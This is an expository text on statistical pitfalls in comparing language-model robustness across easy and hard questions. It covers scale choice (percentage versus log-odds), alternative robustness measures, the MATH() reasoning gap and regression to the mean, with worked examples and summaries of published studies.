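Under random disruption, the easiest questions always lose the most accuracy, and the ceiling does not protect them. Random disruption therefore predicts smaller losses on hard questions even where a constant shift predicts larger ones, such as when accuracy is near 100% on the easy tier and near 75% on the hard tier.

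Claude-3.7-Sonnet's collapse allows a comparison between random disruption and a constant shift. Averaged over the five rewrites, the model lost 56 points on easy exercises, 63 on medium ones and 41 on hard ones. If the rewrites had ruined 56% of its programs at random, it would have lost 51 points on the medium tier and 36 on the hard tier. A constant shift that lowered easy accuracy from 97% to 44% would have lowered medium accuracy by 70 points and hard accuracy by 60. (The calculation starts from 97% because no finite shift can lower a true 100%.) The medium result lies between the two predictions, but the hard result is much closer to the one for random disruption, which is what we would expect if a technical fault had spoiled many programs regardless of difficulty.

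The formula also allows accuracy to rise, but only on questions the model answers worse than chance. A model can score below chance when a wrong option is especially tempting or when the model has a strong habit. In the study by Oza and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o scored about 10% on the most advanced pairs of equivalent but differently written programs. If a fifth of its answers had turned into coin tosses, its score would have risen to about 18% without any better understanding of the programs.

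Random guessing produces a large gain only when many answers become random. With four options and an original accuracy of 10%, a gain of 10 points requires two thirds of the answers to become random. With open answers, a random answer is almost never right, so accuracy drops by about *f* × p, the share of answers that become random times the original accuracy. It can't rise except through a rare lucky guess. Programming exercises have open answers, so random guessing cannot explain Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain on the hard ones.

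Guessing also moves the point of greatest loss above 50%. A more general form of the Rasch model sets a floor at chance level, so accuracy never falls below it, however hard the question is. The loss is then greatest when accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%, which is 62.5% for four-option questions and 75% for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 58% on yes-or-no questions is close to its floor, although the score looks middling.

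In the same study of program pairs, Mistral's balanced accuracy fell 8 points from 76.3% on beginner programs but rose 1.5 points from 58.2% on advanced ones. A shift that lowers balanced accuracy by 8 points from 76.3% would lower it by slightly under 4 points from 58.2%. The chance floor can therefore account for about half of the reduction in the loss, but not for the small gain.

### Differences that vanish on another scale

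Psychologists met the same problem decades ago in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which recall was measured after 5 and 20 seconds in two conditions and fell more in one of them. Recall measures what remains in memory only indirectly. The same four percentages can therefore mean that people forget faster, equally fast or more slowly in the condition with the larger drop, depending on how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of a right answer.

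Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction, and a change of scale can remove the one in Loftus's example. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday case. On a 100 km journey, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only 14, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time.

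Applied to difficulty tiers, the rule depends on the direction of the changes. It covers any scale that keeps higher accuracies above lower ones:

| Easy tier | Hard tier | Can another scale remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls less, and stays below the easy tier | Yes |
| Falls | Does not change at all | No, but a small change is easy to miss |
| Falls | Rises | No |

The middle case is suspect because a test near a floor or ceiling has little power to detect a change, which is why Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions borderline. Of 66 significant interactions in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they classed only four as ones that a change of scale clearly could not remove. When they showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, an example of a removable interaction, only four recognised that it was removable.

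*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always open to more than one interpretation. With two difficulty tiers and two versions of the questions, the three effects are those of difficulty, the alteration and the interaction between them. The interaction is smaller than the average effect of the alteration when both tiers lose accuracy, and larger when one tier loses accuracy and the other gains it.

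Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions can appear or disappear in this way whenever the outcome is yes or no or the scale has limits. Both conditions apply to accuracy. So when both easy and hard questions lose accuracy, we can't say whether the hard ones are more robust without specifying the scale.

Gemini-2.5-Flash's easy and hard scores changed in opposite directions after the story rewrite. Changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall, so the percentage scale can't explain the opposite changes, but chance still could.

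### The science questions in log-odds

For the ARC science questions, a change of scale makes the difference larger. Navarro Carranza reported the results in accuracy, and converting them gives:

| Model | Question set | Accuracy, original → paraphrased | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% → 74% | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% → 69% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% → 84% | 0.54 |
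| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% → 83% | 0.51 |

If paraphrasing had made the Challenge questions harder by the same 0.61 log-odds as the easy ones, Mistral would have fallen from 75% to 62%, a loss of 13 points, but it lost only 6. The ceiling doesn't explain this. Both accuracies are above 50%, where the ceiling limits losses more on easy questions, yet Mistral lost more on those. Allowing for a 25% chance level barely changes the comparison, with shifts of 0.67 for the easy questions and 0.34 for the Challenge ones. The two losses would be equal only on a scale where a given change in accuracy is much larger at low accuracies than at high ones, and there is no obvious reason to choose such a scale.

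It is uncertain whether the difference is real. If no wrong answers became correct after paraphrasing, the gap of 0.31 between Mistral's two shifts has a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.56, which excludes zero. If ten became correct in each set, the interval is −0.03 to 0.66, which includes zero.

Mixing easy and hard questions in one tier could also create part of the gap. In the invented tier, where accuracy is 95% on half the questions and 5% on the other half, a true shift of 0.5 in log-odds on every question lowers overall accuracy from 50% to 47.6%. Converting those two averages to log-odds gives a shift of only 0.1. If ARC-Challenge is more mixed than ARC-Easy for Mistral, its questions will look more robust than they are. Testing this would require Mistral's answers to the individual questions.

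### Estimating the effect of difficulty directly

The usual remedy is to fit a model to the individual answers instead of the averages. In a mixed-effects logistic regression, the log-odds of a right answer to question *i* could be

θ − β*ᵢ* − *d*·A − *g*·A·H

where A is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and H is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one. Each question has its own difficulty β*ᵢ*, which the method treats as a draw from a bell curve, with a separate average for each tier. Because the original and the altered version share the same β*ᵢ*, the comparison stays within pairs.

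An alteration makes easy questions harder by *d* and hard ones by *d* + *g*, measured in log-odds. If *g* is zero, the shift is constant and any difference in percentage points comes from the shape of the curve. If *g* is negative, hard questions lose less even in log-odds, but accuracy on them rises only if *d* + *g* is below zero. Some questions react more strongly than others, so a careful analysis also lets the size of the shift vary by question. If it covers several language models, it must give each one its own ability and sensitivity.

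Of the studies that fit models of this kind, the one by Enevoldsen and colleagues comes closest to addressing the question. They found that generated versions of word problems were harder than the originals by 0.30 in log-odds, and that accuracy was 3.1 points lower on average. If accuracy on every original problem had been exactly 50%, the same shift would have lowered it by more than 7 points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the spread of question difficulties.

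They tested whether the shift was larger in harder languages. Models usually do worse in languages with less text online, but neither the amount of text nor the grammatical distance from English predicted the size of the shift. This is evidence that the shift is roughly constant across languages, but it doesn't show whether the shift is constant across easy and hard questions in the same language.

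Enevoldsen and colleagues also report almost no correlation (−0.02) between the loss in percentage points and a model's accuracy, over 705 pairs of model and language. This doesn't contradict the Rasch prediction. A constant shift produces small losses at low and high accuracy and large ones in the middle, and the correlation can be near zero for such a pattern because it measures only linear relationships.

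Other studies have parts of the right analysis:

- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) includes an explicit term for type of alteration by difficulty, fitted to 28,584 model outputs. The alterations were to a model's chain of thought, and the outcome was whether an error carried through, not accuracy. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the regression explained and the combined term for 0.4%. Because "difficulty" there is a ranking of whole benchmarks, it includes everything else that differs between them.
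- *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) gives every question its own difficulty and compares answers in English with answers in other languages. Its combined term is for language by model size, so it asks whether larger models lose less.
- *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) fits a separate regression to each model and dataset, using a method that estimates the average effect over all questions. The style of the prompt had a significant effect in every case, but separate fits contain no term for difficulty.
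- Shimgekar and colleagues used mixed models on plain accuracy instead of log-odds, which leaves the effects of floors and ceilings in the results.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether about 80 models answer questions about a local culture better in the local language or in English. The cultural and general questions differed in difficulty, so raw losses on the two sets were not comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a Rasch model, which uses the log-odds scale, and subtracted the language gap on general questions from the gap on cultural ones. The result favoured the local language in 98% of cases, including many in which models scored higher on the cultural questions in English. The study kept only models that scored above 35% on every set, which avoided most of the problems that arise near chance level.

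Their method assumes that translation leaves each question's difficulty unchanged, but other evidence is against this. When Enevoldsen and colleagues allowed each template to be harder in some languages than in others, those differences had a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds, more than three times the variation between languages as a whole. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation only partly preserves the ranking of questions by difficulty, with average rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.47 on two benchmarks. Translation changes a question more than rewording does, but paraphrases could have the same effect. In that case, a single *d* averages over questions that became much harder and questions that became easier.

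Another limit is that the Rasch model assumes a gain in ability raises the log-odds equally on every question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a two-parameter model, which also gives each question a discrimination *a* that measures how sharply success depends on ability. The log-odds become *a*(θ − β), so an alteration that reduces a model's effective ability by 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on a question with *a* = 1 but by only 0.25 on one with *a* = 0.5. If the hard questions have low discrimination, perhaps because they are badly worded, they will seem robust even when the loss is measured in log-odds.

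A question may also be hard for one model and easy for another of the same overall ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this by placing models and questions on a map and lowering the log-odds of a right answer as the distance between the model and the question grows. A regression with a single difficulty per question leaves out these differences.

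Small tiers also make shifts in log-odds hard to estimate. Gemini-2.5-Flash began at 100% on the easy exercises, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the result depends on the number chosen. For the story rewrite, the shift on the easy tier is 1.7 if 0.5 is added to each count and 3.1 if 0.1 is added. Mixed models avoid the infinity by using data from other questions and language models, but with tiers this small, the estimate of *g* would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

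## How the choice of robustness measure changes the ranking

Besides accuracy drop, researchers measure robustness by relative drop, flips, consistency and all-variants accuracy. Hard questions can look more robust than easy ones on one measure and less robust on another, even when both measures use the same answers.

### One set of results, five measures

Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard multiple-choice questions, first in their original wording and then reworded. These results are invented:

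| Original, then reworded | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 77 | 20 |
| Right, wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong, right | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong both times, same wrong option | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong both times, different wrong options | 3 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the easy questions and from 30% to 24% on the hard ones.

| Measure | Easy | Hard | More robust tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 6 points | Hard |
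| Relative drop | 11% | 20% | Easy |
| Flip rate (share of questions that flip) | 16% | 14% | Hard |
| Consistency | 81% | 60% | Easy |
| All-variants accuracy | 77% | 20% | Easy |

The relative drop divides the loss by the original accuracy, so each lost point counts three times as much in the hard tier as in the easy one. Flip rate and consistency give different results because switching from one wrong option to another lowers consistency but isn't a flip. The model made 26 such switches on the hard questions and 3 on the easy ones. All-variants accuracy depends mostly on how many questions the model could answer before they were altered. In the hard tier, all-variants accuracy could not have exceeded 30%, however robust the model was.

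Some authors use "flip rate" for any change of answer, including a change from one wrong option to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.0. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-4.1-Nano changing more right answers to wrong ones, while Qwen more often changed one wrong answer to another.

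### MATH() and the reasoning gap

All-variants accuracy also falls with each version of a question that researchers add, and it falls fastest on hard questions, which affects how to interpret an early result about difficulty.

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH into small programs that generate new versions of each problem, and called the result MATH(). In one problem, the solver must find the probability that the two Es in SIXTEEN end up apart when the letters are shuffled. Its program replaces SIXTEEN with other strings of letters. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

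Srivastava and colleagues gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. They called the share of problems credited this way "functional accuracy", and the percentage by which it falls short of accuracy on the originals the "reasoning gap". The gap ranged from 58% to 80% across models from 2023 and grew with difficulty across MATH's five levels. They inferred that the models relied more on memorisation for harder problems.

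The gap would grow with difficulty even if the models had memorised nothing. Suppose the new versions are exactly as hard as the originals, and a model solves each version with probability p, independently of the others. It solves the original with probability p and all four versions with probability p⁴, so

reasoning gap = (p − p⁴) / p = 1 − p³

| Chance of solving each version (p) | All four versions right | Reasoning gap | Difference in points |
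|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 24.4 |
| 70% | 24.0% | 65.7% | 46.0 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 87.5% | 43.8 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 29.2 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 10.0 |

The alteration does no harm in any row, yet the reasoning gap rises from 27% to nearly 100%. The loss in percentage points is smallest in the hardest tier. Comparing the first and last rows would not justify concluding from the reasoning gap that the model memorises hard problems, or from the loss in percentage points that it is especially robust on them.

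The formula assumes that every problem in a tier has the same p and that the results on its versions are independent. The MATH() results don't fit these assumptions. GPT-4 solved 26% of the originals. If it had had an independent 26% chance of solving each version of every problem, it would have solved all four versions of only about 23 problems. It solved all four versions of 541, although Srivastava and colleagues could not vary 239 of those problems, so the new versions were copies of the original.

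The formula can also be tested by changing the number of new versions, *k*, which makes it 1 − p^*k*. GPT-4's gap of 58% after three versions would then correspond to a gap of about 25% after one. But the measured gap was already close to its final value after one new version. GPT-4 apparently solved some problems in nearly every version and others almost only in their original form.

Luck can't plausibly explain all of that. Excluding the 239 fixed problems, GPT-4 solved roughly 1,060 originals and failed at least one new version of 758 of them. If it had a 10% chance of solving each problem like these, it would have needed about 7,600 of them to get 758 originals right by luck, and MATH has only 5,000 test problems. So the new versions were probably harder for GPT-4 than the originals. Memorisation could explain this, but so could the new numbers, which occasionally had ten or more digits.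 The models also had to answer without prompts designed to elicit step-by-step reasoning.

The overall gap is therefore evidence that the new versions caused real losses. Its growth with difficulty is much weaker evidence of increasing memorisation, because the measure grows as accuracy falls, regardless of memorisation. A better test would compare accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on the new versions at each difficulty level, without requiring several right answers in a row.

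Researchers still use all-variants accuracy, now often on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested current models on four versions of each of 136 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their average score was only 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each.

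That is 16 right answers in a row. A model with 97% accuracy would manage this only 61% of the time if its errors were independent, so the errors must cluster in particular tasks. Kelly and colleagues also kept only versions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of elementary tasks.

### Are accurate models also consistent?

If robustness means consistency, models are usually more robust on easy tasks. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, combining two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of added noise and two temperatures (settings for how randomly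 a model picks its words). A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the pairs of model and dataset. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy was 95% to 97% and consistency was 81% to 94%. The expected consistency would be only 33% to 54% if a model had the same chance of success on every question and in every configuration. Because models of different families and sizes followed the same trend, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from competence at the task, and that researchers may not need to work on robustness separately.

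The measure partly ties consistency to accuracy, because the share of questions a model gets right all 24 times can't exceed its average accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average accuracy was 45%, so on average at most 45% of the questions could be consistently right. Accuracy doesn't fully determine consistency, though, because a model can also give the same wrong answer all 24 times. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counted only the consistently right answers, the results looked much the same, which suggests that consistently wrong answers added little to the trend.

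A model can also beat the random baseline just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose it always judges 94 of 100 reviews correctly and tosses a coin on the other six. Its accuracy is 97% and its consistency is 94%, far above the baseline of about 48%. Beating the baseline therefore shows that the model's errors cluster on certain questions, but not that mastering the task made its answers robust to rewording.

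The range of accuracies also matters. The dataset averages run from 45% to 97%, almost entirely in the upper half of the scale, where the p(1 − p) rule already predicts steadier scores as accuracy rises. Below 50%, the trend can reverse, because a model that fails every version of a question has a perfectly steady score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reproduce results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%.

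Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. High accuracy suggests that a model will be fairly consistent, but it doesn't replace a consistency test. Even on IMDB, the least consistent model changed its answer on 19 of 100 reviews.

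The study compares whole datasets, which differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and it measures consistency instead of lost accuracy. Its findings are therefore compatible with studies in which hard questions lose fewer points. In the invented example, the hard tier has both the smaller accuracy drop and the lower consistency.

### When stable accuracy hides flips

Newer models often keep their overall accuracy while many individual results change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark for gpt-5.5 and at most 2.1 for gpt-5.4.

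To find changes that averages can hide, Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them. They measured how much each question's success rate changed, ignoring the direction, and called the average of these changes instability. They also calculated the average loss on the worst-hit tenth of the questions.

Random variation between runs would make both numbers positive even if the added words had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing imaginary "before" and "after" results from the runs without added words, and subtracted it. These are the results for gpt-5.4 with its reasoning mode off:

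| Question set | Original accuracy | Accuracy drop | Instability | Loss on worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 81.2% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPQA | 63.1% | 0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 31.0% | −0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.5% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 18.8 |

GPQA was harder for the model than MMLU-Pro but lost less accuracy, both overall and on the worst-hit tenth. Its success rates on individual questions still changed more. Which set looks more robust depends on whether gains should offset losses.

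Low instability can also be a floor effect. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but its accuracy there was 3.8%, so Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting the low instability as robustness.

A model's uncertainty about a question, measured by how much its results varied without the added words, helped to predict how much the results would change when the words were added, but not in which direction. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured in separate runs. It remained when the change was measured in log-odds, so uncertain questions don't seem to change more only because they have more room to move on the percentage scale.

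The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. A human label such as "hard" is therefore unlikely to predict which questions a given model will start getting wrong or right. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

Tests on computer screens provide a real example of the ranking reversing between easy and hard tasks. For *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) gave three models screenshots of web pages and told them what to click. The easy instructions named the target, such as the "Submit" button. The hard ones described its position, such as the button above "Email". Wang and colleagues then changed the visual style of the pages and the order of their buttons, and repeated the 390 tasks:

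| Model | Original accuracy, easy / hard | Accuracy drop, easy / hard | Flip rate, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% / 65.8% | 1.3 / −0.3 | 9.7% / 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% / 45.0% | 2.8 / 0.1 | 8.7% / 19.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% / 35.0% | 2.4 / 1.0 | 11.2% / 19.2% |

All three models lost less accuracy on the hard instructions, but their results flipped between correct and incorrect about twice as often. Each tier has 780 pairs of results per model, because the models did every task with and without a chain of thought. For Qwen, the published rates work out to 45 losses (correct to incorrect) and 23 repairs (incorrect to correct) on easy instructions, and 75 losses and 74 repairs on hard ones. Its accuracy on hard instructions was stable only because the losses and repairs almost cancelled out.

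In the same data, two kinds of alteration flipped almost the same number of results but lowered accuracy by different amounts. Across all models and instructions, the style change flipped 698 of 4,680 results, and zooming the page out to 70% flipped 726. The style change made 378 results worse and 320 better, which lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. Zooming out made 485 worse and 241 better, which lowered it by about 5.2 points.

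In paired tests, Wang and colleagues found a significant difference between losses and repairs in 9 of 12 comparisons for zooming, but in only 1 of 12 for the style change. Pooling all the style flips into one test would give a p-value of about 0.03, but would treat repeated uses of the same 390 tasks as independent. The style change may cause a small real loss.

The scoring method can also cause flips, even when the question stays the same. Some multiple-choice tests select the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, instead of asking the model to write an answer, so a correct option can lose because its wording is unusual. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParaEval, which gives each option several wordings and scores it by the one the model assigns the highest probability.

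They applied it to ARC-Easy with two small models trained on the same texts, one in English and one in Spanish translation. For the English model, 149 right answers became wrong and 102 wrong ones became right, a net loss of 1.9 points. For the Spanish model, 124 became wrong and 126 became right, a net gain of only 0.1 points even though about a tenth of the results had flipped.

The method of combining the wordings also changed the gap between the models. The English model led by 2.3 points with the original options, by 0.3 when each option got its best wording, and by 4.8 when Janeiro and colleagues averaged over the wordings. Using the best wording tests whether a model can select the right answer in any form. Averaging also penalises a model that can do this but assigns low probability to some wordings of the answer.

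### Splitting the variation between questions and wording

*Brittlebench* offers another measure, the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from the prompt. Let pᵢ be the share of versions in which a model solves question *i*, and let P be its average accuracy over all questions and versions. Then

P(1 − P) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variation. The first term on the right comes from stable differences between questions, and the second from changes between versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues divide the second term by the total to get a brittleness score. If a model solves half the questions in every version and the other half in none, the score is 0%. If it solves every question in half the versions, the score is 100%.

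With two versions, a question that flips has pᵢ = 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the second term before averaging, while all others contribute nothing. In the invented example, the brittleness scores are 31% for the easy tier and 18% for the hard one, although the flip rates are much closer, at 16% and 14%. The easy tier has less total variation because its accuracy is closer to 100%, so its flips make up a larger share of that variation.

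The same effect makes a large difference for Qwen in *GUI-Perturbed*. Its flip rate under the style change was more than twice as high on hard instructions as on easy ones, but its brittleness scores would be about 19% on hard instructions and 18% on easy ones. Qwen therefore looks more robust on hard instructions when measured by accuracy drop, more robust on easy ones when measured by flip rate, and about equally robust on both when measured by brittleness score.

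Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variation in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change also altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The results did not consistently follow benchmark difficulty. Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA. Differences between questions dominated on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. This is doubtful for GPQA, because Llama-3.3-70B, which both studies tested, answered only 46% of the GPQA questions correctly in the experiments by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Models may also have low confidence in their answers to many GPQA questions,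 so that small prompt changes alter those answers.

### Which measure answers which question

| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the alteration change the overall score? | Accuracy drop | Losses and repairs cancel out |
| What share of the original accuracy disappears? | Relative drop | A few questions can produce a large percentage when accuracy starts low |
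| How many results change? | Flip rate, with losses and repairs listed separately | Includes chance flips |
| Will people get the same answer however they ask? | Consistency | Counts repeated wrong answers as robust |
| Will people get the right answer however they ask? | All-variants accuracy | Falls as researchers add versions, especially on hard questions |
| How bad is the damage where it is worst? | Loss on the worst-hit questions | Needs many runs and a correction for noise |
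| Does the model know the answer in any wording? | Score with the best wording | Hides failures with ordinary wordings |
| Does the variation come from the prompt or from differences between questions? | Brittleness score | Depends on the mix of questions |

The most useful data to publish when comparing easy and hard questions is a four-cell table for each tier, showing right and wrong answers before and after alteration. Readers can use it to calculate the accuracy drop, relative drop, flip rate and all-variants accuracy, but they need the answers themselves to calculate consistency. Researchers should also run the unaltered questions twice. If 14% of the hard questions flip after rewording and 12% flip when the model answers the same wording again, the rewording explains very little of the flipping.

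## How sorting and small samples can make hard questions seem to improve

If researchers call questions hard because the tested model failed them, accuracy on those questions will tend to rise in a second test even if nobody alters them. The model's accuracy starts at 0% on the questions it failed and 100% on the questions it solved, so any change must be a rise for the first group and a fall for the second.

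This effect is called regression to the mean. Items picked for an extreme first score tend to score nearer the average when tested again. When a model answers partly at random, luck helps determine which questions it fails and which it solves, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has its own chance *p* of solving each question, and these chances follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1. The average of *p* is 0.5 and its variance is 0.05, so the average of *p*² is 0.5² + 0.05 = 0.3. The model solves a question twice in a row with probability *p*², which gives:

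- Solved on the first run: average of *p*² / average of *p* = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% right on the retest
- Failed on the first run: average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% right on the retest

Out of 1,000 questions, the model solves about 500 on the first run. On the retest it solves 300 of those and 200 of the others, so it again gets 500 right. But accuracy has fallen by 40 percentage points on the "easy" questions, which it solved the first time, and risen by 40 on the "hard" ones, which it missed.

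The bias can even hide a real drop in accuracy. If an alteration turns a tenth of the right answers into wrong ones, the model will score 54% on the easy questions and 36% on the hard ones. The hard questions then seem to gain 36 points over the first run, but compared with an unaltered retest, they lose 4 points and the easy ones lose 6.

### How large the bias is in real models

Real models are usually more predictable than this. The size of the bias depends on ρ, the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from lasting differences between questions. If P is the model's overall accuracy, then on a retest

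accuracy on failed questions = P(1 − ρ)

accuracy on solved questions = P + ρ(1 − P)

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured ρ by running 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times on each of four small models. The retest scores below follow from the formulas:

| Model | Accuracy | ρ | Failed questions on a retest | Solved questions on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) example | 50.0% | 0.20 | 40% | 60% |
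| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 0.78 | 8% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 0.96 | 2% | 98% |

An automatic gain of 8 points is much smaller than one of 40, but still larger than many of the differences between tiers that robustness studies report.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, also found that most questions are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Qwen3-8B solved 1,148 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions in all 64 of its runs. If the questions' solve rates followed a Beta(2,2) distribution, it would have solved only about two of them every time. But high accuracy increases the bias on failed questions, because a strong model's failures are more often slips. With the same ρ as Llama 3, a model with 93% accuracy would solve about 20% of its failed questions on a retest.

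### Sorting by several runs, other models or people

Sorting by more runs reduces the bias. With a Beta(2,2) spread, a model that solved a question in *k* of *n* runs has an expected chance of (*k* + 2) / (*n* + 4) of solving it in a new run. Suppose the hard tier contains every question that the model solved in at most a quarter of the sorting runs:

| Sorting runs | Hard-tier score in those runs | Expected score in new runs | Gain without any alteration |
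|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points |
| 4 | 15.4% | 32.7% | 17.3 |
| 16 | 16.0% | 22.8% | 6.8 |
| 64 | 16.2% | 18.2% | 2.0 |

Sorting questions by human labels or other models' failures avoids this bias, because neither depends on the tested model's luck on a particular run. The hard tier then has the same expected score on both runs. The bias partly returns if the tested model's own failures help define the tiers, or if the model was used to select the questions. For example, when building *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so the models used for screening would probably score a little higher on a second attempt.

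Roh and colleagues used LeetCode's difficulty labels, which don't depend on Gemini's answers, so regression to the mean can't explain Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain on hard programming exercises.

### The ImageNet replication

The best-documented case of this bias comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

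Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed each image to at least ten online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it matched its label. They then chose new images with about the same selection frequencies as the originals. The average was 73% for the new set and 71% for the old.

They concluded that the models performed poorly on slightly harder images. When they instead chose the images with the highest selection frequencies, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set.

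Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching had made the new images harder. A selection frequency from ten workers is noisy, and the new images came from a large pool of photographs that often fitted their labels poorly. Some mediocre images got high scores by luck and entered the new set as matches for clearer ones.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins seem to match coins rigged to always land heads, but when flipped again, they land heads only about half the time.

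In their simplified model, the new set is a mixture: a share *n* / (*n* + α + β) of the images has the intended quality, and the rest are no better than the pool. Here *n* is the number of workers, and α and β describe the spread of the pool. With ten workers and a Beta(2,2) pool, 29% of the new images would be ordinary candidates from the pool.

The prediction held when 40 new workers judged each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had previously been 2 points higher. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) of the original 11.7 points.

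They had also screened workers more strictly, which might have affected the comparison, so they reanalysed the data from the first experiment. When they matched images using five workers' answers and checked them against the other workers' answers, the matching scores were 2 to 3 points too high. Using five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise caused part of the gap.

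Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later offered another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one label. The gap shrank substantially when they accounted for all valid labels.

The same kind of noise doesn't always distort results much. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes the bias in its own label checks but finds it too small to change any of its conclusions.

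### Language-model studies that sort by the model's own answers

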